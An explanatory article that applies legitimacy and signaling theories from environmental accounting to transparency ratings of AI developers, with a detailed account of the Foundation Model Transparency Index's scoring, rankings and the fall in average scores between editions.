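# Transparency ratings of AI developers, read through legitimacy and signaling theories

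## Two theories of why companies disclose

Transparency ratings are scores that outside organizations give AI developers such as IBM, Google and OpenAI for how much they publish about their models and the risks of those models. Companies choose much of what they publish, so the ratings raise two questions that accounting researchers have argued over since 1980 in studies of pollution. The first is why a company would tell outsiders more than it has to, and the second is whether companies that disclose more also behave better.

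*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and partner universities, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about large general-purpose AI models. IBM scored 95, against a mean of 41. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are much better known for research on AI safety, all finished well below IBM. If the score measures responsibility, IBM is by far the most careful of the 13 developers, but that conclusion does not follow if the score measures public relations.

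Under legitimacy theory, firms voluntarily disclose information to keep or regain public approval, so disclosure follows pressure rather than good performance. Under signaling theory, good performers disclose what poor performers could not profitably imitate. Legitimacy theory grew out of sociology and the study of organizations, and signaling theory out of economics. Accounting researchers have compared them as competing explanations of corporate environmental reporting. Neither theory was designed with AI in mind, so applying them to AI developers is an interpretation, and it depends on how closely a company's reporting on AI risk resembles a manufacturer's reporting on its emissions.

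### Legitimacy theory

John Dowling and Jeffrey Pfeffer's *Organizational Legitimacy* (1975), an early statement of legitimacy theory, defined legitimacy as the fit between the values associated with an organization and those of the society around it. Where the two diverge, the organization risks legal, economic and social penalties, so its managers have a reason to close the gap, or at least appear to. Dowling and Pfeffer examined the case of the American Institute for Foreign Study, which runs study programs abroad, and also discussed corporate donations, the make-up of boards and the content of annual reports. O'Donovan's *Environmental disclosures in the annual report* (2002) summarizes the theory as the claim that a corporation can continue to operate successfully only if it behaves in ways society considers acceptable.

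Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. An organization has pragmatic legitimacy when its audience benefits from it, moral legitimacy when its audience thinks it does right, and cognitive legitimacy when people understand it and take it for granted. He also treated gaining, maintaining and repairing legitimacy as different tasks. A young company may publish a long report to gain legitimacy, while an old one may do so to repair its legitimacy after an accident.

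The standard example of repair is the oil industry's response to the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which happened when the tanker ran aground off Alaska in 1989. Dennis Patten, an accounting researcher, compared other petroleum companies' reports from before and after the spill. *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?* (Cho, Maurice and colleagues, 2016), a review of this literature, reports that he found a significant rise in environmental disclosure. The size of the increase varied with how large the company was and whether it owned part of Alyeska, the pipeline consortium in Alaska. Since the accident was Exxon's, the other companies most likely disclosed more because the public had begun to watch the whole industry.

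According to *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation*, organizations that pursue legitimacy also risk "protesting too much", and audiences may come to see them as manipulative. If so, a firm under pressure does not always gain by saying more.

Even supporters of legitimacy theory have reservations about it. Deegan (2002), in *Introduction*, the opening paper of a journal issue on social and environmental disclosure, called it a useful but relatively under-developed theory of managers' behavior. Deegan (2019), in *Legitimacy theory*, was still asking for a "necessary makeover". *Seeking legitimacy* (2019) describes the theory as almost constantly under attack and criticizes recent articles on corporate responsibility in *The Accounting Review* for not even acknowledging it. One reason for caution is that the theory is hard to refute, because it can accommodate managers who seek approval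 by publishing more, publishing less or changing the subject.

### Signaling theory

Signaling theory starts from a market in which one side knows more than the other. Michael Spence supplied the classic example in a 1973 article on hiring. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is. But if a degree takes able people less effort than it takes others, able people may find it worth getting while the rest do not. The employer can then infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful for the job. The inference depends on the difference in effort, because a degree that anyone could get with the same small effort would be no evidence of ability.

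Accounting researchers call their version of signaling theory voluntary disclosure theory, and Cho and colleagues trace it to papers by Robert Verrecchia in 1983 and Ronald Dye in 1985. Investors who cannot tell clean firms from dirty ones tend to value them alike, which undervalues the clean ones. A firm with low toxic emissions therefore has a reason to publish its figures. A firm with high emissions could match those figures only by cleaning up or by lying, and lying would hurt it if someone found out, so it discloses less or nothing at all.

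Verrecchia also explains why good performers sometimes keep quiet. Disclosure can have a proprietary cost, which is what a firm loses by revealing information that competitors, litigants or attackers could use. A manager with good news will publish it only if the gain exceeds that cost. When a firm is silent, outsiders therefore cannot be sure whether it is hiding a poor record or protecting a valuable secret.

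### The dispute in environmental accounting

Pollution gave researchers a way to test the theories because there are records of it outside companies' own publications, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency's Toxic Release Inventory. A researcher can score a firm's reports for environmental content and compare the score with the toxic releases listed for that firm. More disclosure by cleaner firms would support signaling theory, and more by dirtier firms would support legitimacy theory.

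Patten (2002), in *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, compared the two for 131 US firms. He measured disclosure in their 1990 annual reports and performance using 1988 toxic release data, which became available in 1990. With firm size and industry held constant, the worse performers disclosed more, and the relation was stronger outside the environmentally sensitive industries. Patten argued that firms in less sensitive industries normally face little policy pressure, but expose themselves to it when they perform badly and respond by disclosing more.

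*Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Clarkson, Li and colleagues, 2008) found the opposite, that firms with better environmental performance disclosed more, as signaling theory predicts. The study covered 191 firms from the five most polluting US industries. It counted only what firms chose to disclose in environmental and social responsibility reports or on their websites, and scored this with an index based on the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative, a body that sets standards for such reports. Its measures of performance included toxic emissions and the treatment of toxic waste. But Clarkson and colleagues also reported a pattern in the data that signaling theory could not explain, which they labeled "legitimization".

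The two studies looked at different documents from different sets of firms, so neither refutes the other. Later work did not settle the matter. Cho and colleagues cite a 2007 study of 74 US firms that followed Clarkson's analytical framework and still found that poor performers disclosed more. Clarkson himself was lead author of a 2011 study that found the same among 51 Australian mining and manufacturing firms.

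Cho and colleagues then identified 27 studies and pooled the 16 that gave enough data, which covered 2,672 companies. The average correlation between environmental disclosure and environmental performance was 0.013, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.796). But they estimated that about 82% of the variation between the studies was not due to chance sampling, and the decade of the data was the only factor they found that accounted for it.

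The average could also be zero because the relationship between performance and disclosure is U-shaped. Two studies in the review, one of 363 US firms and the other of 533 listed Chinese firms, found that the best and worst performers both disclosed more than the firms in the middle. Signaling theory would then be right about the best performers and legitimacy theory about the worst, but a method that tests only for a linear relationship would miss this. The theories also conflict only in ordinary times. Cho and colleagues conclude that disclosure after environmental disasters is clearly a response to social and political pressure.

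### Hard and soft disclosure

Part of the confusion comes from counting hard and soft disclosure together. Hard disclosure is specific information that an outsider could check, such as a test result with its method, a quantity or a named external evaluator. Soft disclosure is a statement of values, aims, policies or intentions that any firm could easily make. Rotman School of Management's *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most* (2007), a press release on the Clarkson study, gives the examples of a firm comparing its performance with industry averages (hard) and a firm stating that it has an environmental policy (soft). According to the release, companies shamed into disclosure by bad press tended to give out more of the soft kind.

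If an AI developer published the rate at which its model complied with dangerous requests, described the test, and named the outside group that ran it, that would be hard disclosure. A sentence about the company's commitment to safety would be soft. Many statements fall in between, so researchers have to choose where to draw the line. In *The Mix of Soft and Hard Information in ESG Reports*, a study of environmental, social and governance reporting, Anantharaman, Huang and Zhao (2021) used quantitative or specific language as a proxy for hard information and boilerplate or forward-looking language as a proxy for soft information.

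In signaling theory, a signal has to be hard to fake, which rules out most soft disclosure. Legitimacy theory predicts soft disclosure from poor performers, because it lets them seek approval without revealing their record. Hummel and Schlick, in *The Relationship between Sustainability Performance and Sustainability Disclosure*, tested both theories on 195 listed European companies for 2011. They used fourteen environmental and social indicators, including energy use, waste and employee turnover. Disclosure on an indicator counted as high quality if the company gave company-wide figures that met the reporting guidelines, and as low quality if it gave anything less. Good performers provided more high-quality disclosure and poor performers more low-quality disclosure. Hummel and Schlick conclude that both theories hold, signaling theory for high-quality disclosure and legitimacy theory for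 low-quality disclosure.

A weakness of this otherwise attractive answer is that Hummel and Schlick calculated each company's performance from data the company itself supplied. They checked for this problem in several ways. For example, about two thirds of the firms had paid for external assurance of their reports, and the result held both for those firms and for the rest.

Hard disclosure can also mislead if a company picks which facts to publish. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016) describes "selective disclosure", in which a company releases many relatively unimportant environmental indicators and withholds the important ones, so that its record looks better than it is. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (Kim and Cheng, 2024) similarly found that, among US firms on Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange, poor environmental performers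 disclosed more information of little financial consequence and less of the kind that matters to investors. A count of hard facts is better evidence than a count of pages, but someone still has to check which facts are missing.

More reporting does not necessarily bring more hard information. *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* (2026) used large language models to analyze more than 15,000 documents published by over 2,100 US companies between 1998 and 2023. It found that as sustainability reporting became common, the reports became less specific and quantitative, and the share of puffery grew.

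### Disclosure scores and practice ratings

A disclosure score rates how much a company has made public, so a company could in principle earn full marks by describing poor safety work thoroughly. A practice rating is meant to measure how well a company manages risk. Finding out whether open companies are also careful requires both ratings, based on separate evidence. If the people rating practice rely on what companies publish, the two ratings will tend to agree for that reason alone.

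Environmental ratings have gone wrong in this way. In 2012 Cho, Patten and two other accounting researchers published a study of *Newsweek*'s 2009 ranking of green companies and of membership in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of supposed leaders in sustainability. According to Illinois State University's *Accounting Professors Investigate Impacts of 'Words' versus 'Actions'*, firms with worse environmental performance disclosed more, and firms that disclosed more had better reputation scores and were more likely to be in the index. The worse performers therefore tended to do better on both measures. According to *CSR*, an account from Cho's business school, ESSEC, the fund managers who chose the index's members relied on companies' questionnaire answers and their own reports, which may explain the result. Hummel and Schlick used membership in this index as a second measure of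 performance, so that check adds little to their case.

Ratings of management systems can fail too. *Measuring corporate environmental performance* (2010) reports that the firms with the most advanced reporting and environmental management practices tended to have higher toxic releases and a poorer record of complying with environmental law. Large firms in dirty industries may need such practices more, but a rater who looked only at the practices would have ranked the firms in the wrong order.

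Some raters of AI developers score disclosure, and others score practice. Stanford's index scores disclosure. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, rates practice, with seven experts grading nine companies. The experts work from public materials and a survey that the companies answer, much as the managers of the Dow Jones index did, so their grades depend partly on disclosure. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how companies manage risk. Outside testers examine the models themselves, but AI has no agreed counterpart to the Toxic Release Inventory that could be used to check the other ratings.

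## What each theory predicts for AI developers

Signaling theory has formal models, so its predictions follow from assumptions about what disclosure costs and what outsiders can check. Legitimacy theory has no comparable models, and it makes looser predictions based on a general account of how managers respond to pressure.

### Unraveling

In the simplest model, publishing is free and outsiders can verify whatever a firm publishes. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that almost every firm will then disclose, because outsiders treat silence as bad news. Economists call this unraveling.

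Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains the pressure to disclose with students' grades. Suppose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. An employer will assume that the silent students average 2.9, so those above 2.9 would do better to reveal their grades. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 have the same reason to reveal theirs. This continues until only a student with the lowest possible grades has nothing to gain from revealing them.

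*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that any hidden fact is unfavorable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. This requires that the buyer can verify even the claim that the salesman has nothing more to report. No outsider can verify that about a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, risk tests and safeguards. The paper also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones up to the limit, which may be closer to what happens with system cards longer than 200 pages.

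Unraveling is often incomplete in practice. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of AI markets in which buyers cannot judge quality, notes that sellers delay or bury unfavorable information, and that developers can choose what goes into their model cards and benchmark results.

### Why a careful firm may keep quiet

Verrecchia's proprietary cost stops the unraveling at some threshold T. Firms with quality above T pay the cost c and publish, and the rest stay silent. A firm at the threshold does equally well either way, so T − c equals the average quality of the silent firms.

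Suppose that developers' care is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and that disclosure costs 2. The threshold is then 4, so developers above 4 publish and the rest stay silent. The silent developers average 2, and a developer at 4 would also end up with 2 if it published, after subtracting the cost. Outsiders treat a fairly careful developer at 3.9 exactly like one at 0. If the cost rises to 5, even a developer at 10 gains nothing by publishing, so everyone stays silent.

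A common criticism of the model is that it assumes disclosure costs every firm the same. According to Smith, the cost depends largely on how the news affects competitors. A firm publishes good news that discourages its rivals, but tends to hide good news that would help them or attract new ones. Publishing how often its model refuses dangerous requests probably gives an AI developer's rivals little they can use. Publishing its training data and methods could help them catch up, and fully describing its safeguards could help attackers bypass them.

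*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers also withhold information that would cost the firm nothing to reveal. One reason is that outsiders do not know whether a manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one who has none. Suppose that disclosure is free, results fall on the same scale from 0 to 10, and half of developers have never run a particular risk test. Those that have run it will publish only results above about 4.1. If only one developer in ten has not run it, the threshold falls to 2.4. As a test becomes routine, outsiders therefore have more reason to suspect that a silent developer is hiding a bad result. The model suits AI risk better than company earnings, because every firm knows something about its earnings, while a developer may not have tested for a new danger.

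Silence is just as ambiguous in practice. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most of them publicly acknowledge no such risks, so outsiders cannot tell which ones manage the risks quietly and which do not manage them.

### The separating condition and cheap talk

While unraveling concerns facts that a firm already has, signaling concerns a costly action that a firm takes in order to be believed. Spence (1973) gives a numerical hiring example in *Job Market Signaling*. One group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less able group 1 and the more able group 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1, so if y is between 1 and 2, only the more able workers find it worthwhile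 and the requirement separates the groups.

Able workers do not necessarily gain from signaling. If the groups are equal in size, an employer who ignored education would pay everyone 1.5, which is more than able workers have left after paying for their education. A careful AI developer might likewise prefer that nobody expected external tests, but still take them because its silence would count against it.

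By the same logic, disclosure separates careful firms from careless ones only if the benefit of being believed careful exceeds the burden of disclosure for a careful firm but falls short of it for a careless one.

Cheap talk, at the other extreme, consists of claims that anyone can make without expense or effort and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) showed that such talk can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. If the listener is only deciding whether to respond in a certain way, and the speaker wants that response whatever the truth is, the talk conveys nothing (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*). Developers want the public to think they are careful even if they aren't, so outsiders learn nothing when a developer says it takes safety seriously.

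Unsupported claims can sometimes be believable. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller does not mind which one sells, so the customer can believe what the seller says about which is better. In the example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. For a similar reason, a developer might be believed if it says, without evidence, that its safeguards are weaker against one danger than another.

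*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from verifiable disclosure, where firms can withhold information but not lie, to cheap talk, where they can lie freely. Hard and soft disclosure roughly match those two ends. Much of what developers publish falls in between, since a false test result may bring lawsuits or embarrassment even if few outsiders could repeat the test.

### A worked example

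Suppose that being believed careful is worth 10 to a developer, and that there are three things it could publish.

| Disclosure | Cost to a careful firm | Cost to a careless firm | Who publishes | What outsiders learn about care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of an external test | 4 | 12 | Only the careful firm | Which firm is careful |
| Policy statement | 1 | 1 | Both | Nothing |
| Training data | 15 | 15 | Neither | Nothing |

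The careful firm gains 6 from the test. The careless firm would lose 2, because it would have to fix its model first or risk a public failure. Either firm would give up 1 to issue a policy statement rather than be the only one without a policy, but once both have issued statements, the statements no longer distinguish them. A firm would lose more by publishing its training data than a reputation for care is worth, so silence about data is not evidence of carelessness.

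The result depends on how large the benefit is. If being believed careful were worth 14, the careless firm would take the test too, and the test would no longer distinguish the two. If it were worth only 3, neither firm would take it. The second case may be closer to the current situation, since *Unmitigated?* argues that companies that disclose AI risks gain little credit and may even invite criticism.

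The example also shows how a disclosure score can fail to identify the careful firm. If a rater gives one point for each item, the careful firm scores 2 and the careless firm 1. Suppose a second careless firm can publish its training data at a cost of 5 and win business worth 6 by doing so. It publishes the data and a policy, skips the test, and also scores 2. The test alone would still identify the careful firm.

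### Predictions on four points

| Point | Signaling theory | Legitimacy theory | Do they predict the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between disclosure and practice | Positive, for items that cost careless firms more | Negative, because worse performers face more pressure | No, except that neither expects a clear link where secrecy is worth more than approval |
| Hard and soft content | Careful firms publish more hard facts, and all firms publish soft statements | Firms under pressure add mostly soft statements | Partly: both expect careless firms to publish mostly soft statements |
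| Timing | Disclosure follows good results | Disclosure follows public criticism, of the firm or its industry | Partly: both can explain a rise after a scandal |
| Place in a ranking | Careful firms at the top, and a mixed group of silent firms at the bottom | Firms bunch at the level the public accepts, with the most criticized above it | Partly: both can explain bunching |

Each theory's prediction about the sign needs a qualification. Signaling theory concerns care that outsiders cannot already see. Smith points out that if everyone knows a firm is more profitable than others, the theory gives no good reason to expect more disclosure from it, because investors judge its silence against higher expectations. Anthropic's reputation for safety research is therefore not enough to predict that it will top a disclosure ranking. In legitimacy theory, pressure also depends on size and fame. A very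 large developer might publish a lot even if its practice were only average, so a fair test has to compare firms of similar prominence, as Patten tried to do by holding firm size constant.

Both theories expect careless developers to publish mostly soft statements, so finding this would not help to choose between them. It would be more useful to know whether careful developers publish more hard facts. Soft statements may also be losing whatever value they had. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) attributes exaggerated corporate claims about AI partly to the falling cost of producing signals. Language models now let any company produce a polished policy document for almost nothing.

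Signaling theory can also explain an increase in disclosure after a scandal, because a scandal makes it more valuable for a firm to be seen as careful. In the worked example, a rise in that value from 3 to 10 would lead the careful firm to take the external test. Which firms respond, and how, is therefore better evidence than timing. External tests taken by careful firms would support signaling theory, while statements from the firms under attack would support legitimacy theory.

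The largest study of timing so far found that companies rarely changed their risk disclosures after AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had listed in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For 1,901 incidents, it covered filings from both before and after. The company listed that type of risk both before and after the incident in 44.5% of these cases, never listed it in 50%, and added it only afterwards in 5.2%. About 1% of incidents led the company to revise its text to refer to the incident.

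Legitimacy theory predicts more reaction than this. But the filings are for investors, and companies can be sued over misstatements in them. A company worried about public approval would more likely respond in a blog post or a system card, so the study is only weak evidence against the theory.

The prediction about rankings is the hardest to test because the best firms sometimes disclose the least. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not display them either. If well-regarded AI developers behave the same way, they will land in the middle or lower part of a disclosure ranking for reasons unrelated to poor practice. Some of the environmental studies found the reverse, a U-shape in which the best and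 worst firms disclosed the most. A ranking of 13 companies is too small to tell these patterns apart confidently.

### Costly signals in AI

Most writing on signaling by AI developers draws on international relations, where the usual question is how a state can make a promise or threat believable. The main early work is *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. The report defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to follow through.

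CSET distinguishes four kinds of cost, a scheme that comes from the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*:

- Tying hands: a public commitment that is embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs: spending at the outset that the sender cannot recover, such as building test facilities.
- Installment costs: a price that the sender goes on paying in the future, such as continued verification of AI systems.
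- Reducible costs: an expense up front that later benefits can offset, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

One of the report's three case studies covers companies' releases of large language models. It treats Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released something similar as an installment cost that showed willingness to avoid a rush to market. In a later case, according to University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected technology partners because of the model's hacking abilities.

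Both decisions probably cost Anthropic sales, but Spence's condition also requires the delay to cost a careful developer less than a careless one. That may be the case if a careful developer expects to avoid accidents by waiting and a careless one ignores that benefit. But a delay might also cost little for a developer that is short of computing power or simply wants good publicity. CSET itself warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that transparency can conflict with privacy and security.

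Tying hands is the most important kind of signal for safety policies because it can turn cheap talk into a credible promise. In the earlier example, publishing a policy statement costs either firm 1. If a firm caught breaking its policy also loses 30, the careful firm keeps its policy and pays only 1. The careless firm expects to pay 1 plus 30 times the chance of being caught, which exceeds the benefit of 10 once that chance is above 30%. Below 30%, both firms publish, so the policy doesn't help outsiders tell them apart. The value of a promise thus depends on how well outsiders can check it. Companies' records on promises vary widely. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored their implementation of one set of pledges from 13.3% to 83.3%.

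*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) took a broader view than the CSET report, which came out some months later. It counted ordinary conduct as a signal, as well as practices such as using model cards or allowing audits. It suggested asking how easily a developer could send a signal without doing what it stands for, how the signal's meaning depends on context, and whether bad incentives change that meaning over time. For example, a model card might be a credible signal when few companies publish one, but not once everyone does.

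In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the four kinds of cost to how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties. The first is a power shift, which may make breaking the promise so advantageous that the original cost looks trivial. An aggressive state would then accept that cost and wait for the chance to break the promise. The second is a type shift, in which the promiser changes, for example because new people take over. The paper discusses states, but both difficulties plausibly apply to companies. A developer may keep a promise to delay dangerous models while those models would earn little, but break it when they would earn a great deal or when its leadership changes.

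Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a market where outsiders can see documentation better than safety. A vendor chooses how open to be to auditing and how much to spend on reducing harm. Customers buy only if its openness reaches a minimum standard. The vendor meets that standard exactly, but may still do less to reduce harm than would be best for society. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance. Customers who would find it expensive to switch have little reason to monitor the vendor, which makes the problem worse.

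In the model's numerical example, the best level of harm reduction is 0.60. Without independent audits, the vendor chooses 0.23 when switching is expensive and 0.33 when switching is easier. It reaches 0.60 only when switching is easier and there are independent audits. The numbers are illustrative, but the model gives another reason why companies might score similarly in a disclosure ranking without being equally careful.

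### Explanations that need neither theory

Business customers may ask for the information. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells other firms access to its AI model. It assumes the developer is not liable for accidents and suffers no direct damage to its reputation, but the developer still has a reason to invest in safety because its customers bear the costs of accidents and will pay for a safer model. A company like IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, might publish a lot because buyers' legal and purchasing departments want documents. If so, its disclosures should focus on what those buyers ask for and change little in response to public criticism.

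Copyright litigation could explain why developers say little about their training data, since listing it may give evidence to authors and publishers who want to sue them. This legal risk would lower the scores of careful and careless developers alike on questions about data, but should not affect what they publish about risk tests. A total score alone would not show this difference.

Some disclosure is mandatory. US securities law requires listed companies to report risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as such a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. These companies probably did not all become more careful, or more anxious about public approval, in two years. Legal duties can also make disclosure less informative. Earlier research on cybersecurity found that companies' risk statements were associated with later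 breaches, but the link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to report the risk regardless of their exposure. Laws that require frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, to publish safety documents could have the same effect.

Finally, a score may depend on how well a company responds to the rater. Some raters send companies questionnaires or invite them to submit evidence, so a company that assigns a capable team to respond can earn points for information that its competitors also have but did not submit. If a company's score rises suddenly in the year it first cooperates, without new tests or policies, that would suggest this explanation.

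## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's index is the longest-running disclosure score for AI companies, with three editions since 2023. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company's score is the number it satisfies.

### How the researchers score a company

The indicators fall into three domains. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, including training data, human labor, computing power and energy. The 30 model indicators cover its properties, capabilities, risks, safeguards and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover who uses the model, what the company lets them do, and how the company monitors for problems.

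Every indicator counts equally, so a company earns as many points for publishing how much water it used in training as for publishing the results of its risk tests. Only ten of the 100 indicators come under the headings of risks and of safeguards built into the model.

Developers can also earn points by disclosing that they lack a policy or practice. Under the criteria in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, a developer can earn the point on legal protection for outside researchers by saying that it has no such policy, and the point on safeguards added in the last phase of training by reporting that it adds none.

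*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 of the 23 companies contacted. It assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4. Seven companies wrote their own reports: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta (Stanford CRFM, 2025). They had four weeks, or up to six on request, to answer every indicator. The index team wrote the other six reports from official company documents, with help from an AI agent that searched the companies' websites.

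Two team members then scored each company independently on all 100 indicators. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Agreement was about 85% in the two earlier editions. Because most answers earn no point, two people awarding points at random, at the rate of the provisional scores, would agree about 57% of the time. The much higher actual rate suggests that the criteria are clear, but it isn't evidence that the companies' statements are true.

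The team next sent each company its provisional scores and gave it a week to respond. Many companies followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.7 points, almost a quarter of the average final score. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained the most, 19 points.

Both the Stanford center that produces the index and the center's parent institute have partnerships with some of the rated companies, including Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues say these partnerships did not affect the scores.

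### One indicator

Developers earn the point for the compute provider indicator by disclosing who supplied the computing power to build the model. A single sentence naming a cloud company is enough, and nine of the 13 developers earned the point. A developer with several suppliers is expected to make a reasonable effort to describe how the work was divided. Anthropic pointed to announcements that it had chosen Google Cloud as its cloud provider and Amazon's cloud business as its primary training partner, and it called further detail confidential. The scorers gave Anthropic a 0 because they could not tell which supplier had provided the computing power for Claude Opus 4.

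OpenAI also scored 0 on this indicator, but it named no supplier. An outsider learns more from Anthropic's answer, but a yes-or-no score cannot show the difference.

Similar statements can also get different scores. Anthropic earned the point for disclosing how it acquires training data with a system card passage that mentions web crawling, licensed data, internally generated data, and data from paid contractors and users who had opted in. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records a 0 for OpenAI, whose system card mentions public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Anthropic's list is more specific, but many readers would learn about as much from either.

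### Three editions

In October 2023 the team scored ten companies using only public information, and the average was 37. The best scores ranged from 47 to 54. *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, called these top scores unimpressive.

In May 2024 the average score rose to 58. The indicators were the same, but the team now asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. This request caused much of the rise. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

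In December 2025 the average fell to 41. The table gives the ranking, with earlier scores where they exist.

| Rank | Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report | Frontier Model Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company | No |
| 2 | Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company | No |
| 3 | AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company | No |
| 4 | Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team | Yes |
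| 5 | Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company | Yes |
| 6 | Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company | Yes |
| 7 | OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company | Yes |
| 8 | DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Index team | No |
| 9 | Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company | Yes |
| 10 | Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Index team | No |
| 11 | Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index team | No |
| 12= | Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Index team | No |
| 12= | xAI | – | – | 14 | Index team | No |

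The paper gives two totals for Anthropic, 43 and 46, and two for Meta, 28 and 31. Only the higher figures produce the published average of 40.69, which Stanford CRFM rounds to 41 on the index's website. The lower ones would produce 40.23.

In late July 2026, the index's website still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest. Articles saying the average score fell to 40 "in 2026" are probably restating the December result, since Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported an average of 40.

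Six companies appear in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Meta ranked first among them in 2023 and OpenAI second. Both improved slightly in 2024, but AI21 Labs overtook them, and Anthropic moved ahead of OpenAI. By 2025 Meta was last of the six and OpenAI second to last, while AI21 Labs, which had been fifth in 2023, was first.

Meta's score almost halved between 2024 and 2025. The loss was spread across all three domains, with 8 points lost upstream, 13 on the model and 8 downstream. The score fell partly because Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, the model the team scored in 2025.

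### Did companies become less transparent?

Almost two thirds of the 17-point fall in the average score, from 58 to 41, came from a change in which companies the team scored. Five companies left after the 2024 edition, and they had averaged about 63. Four of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition were new, and they averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55 to 49.

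Fewer companies also wrote their own reports, as the share of contacted companies that agreed to do so fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. All nine companies that appeared in both editions wrote their own in 2024, but in 2025 the team had to write the reports for Anthropic and Mistral, a French developer. The average score of the other seven fell from 56 to 54.

The overall fall was small, but the companies' scores moved further apart. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, a US company that sells AI to businesses, gained 16. The other five companies lost between 2 and 29 points.

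A company's refusal to write a report may be a step away from openness, and Wan and colleagues call the drop in participation a regression in procedure. But they note that Anthropic's staff worked extensively with them on the report their team had drafted. The researchers could not tell whether the company put more or less effort into transparency than the year before.

The indicators changed even more than the companies did. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the team made the remaining 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Many of the changes made the requirements stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically tried to improve in the last phase of training. The team also began to count a company's tests as reproducible only if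 the code and prompts were open source.

A few changes made points easier to earn. Several questions about data now cover only the five largest sources, and a developer can get credit for saying that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it. But the test probably became harder overall, so a company that published the same information in both years would likely have lost points. This makes the gains by IBM and Writer more striking. However, the team also gave companies sample answers for the first time in 2025, and almost every IBM answer follows the sample format, so some of IBM's improvement may come from learning how to answer.

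Comparing what a company said about the same subject in each year avoids most of these problems. Wan and colleagues give these examples of companies that disclosed less.

| Company | Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Amount of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Supplier of computing power | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
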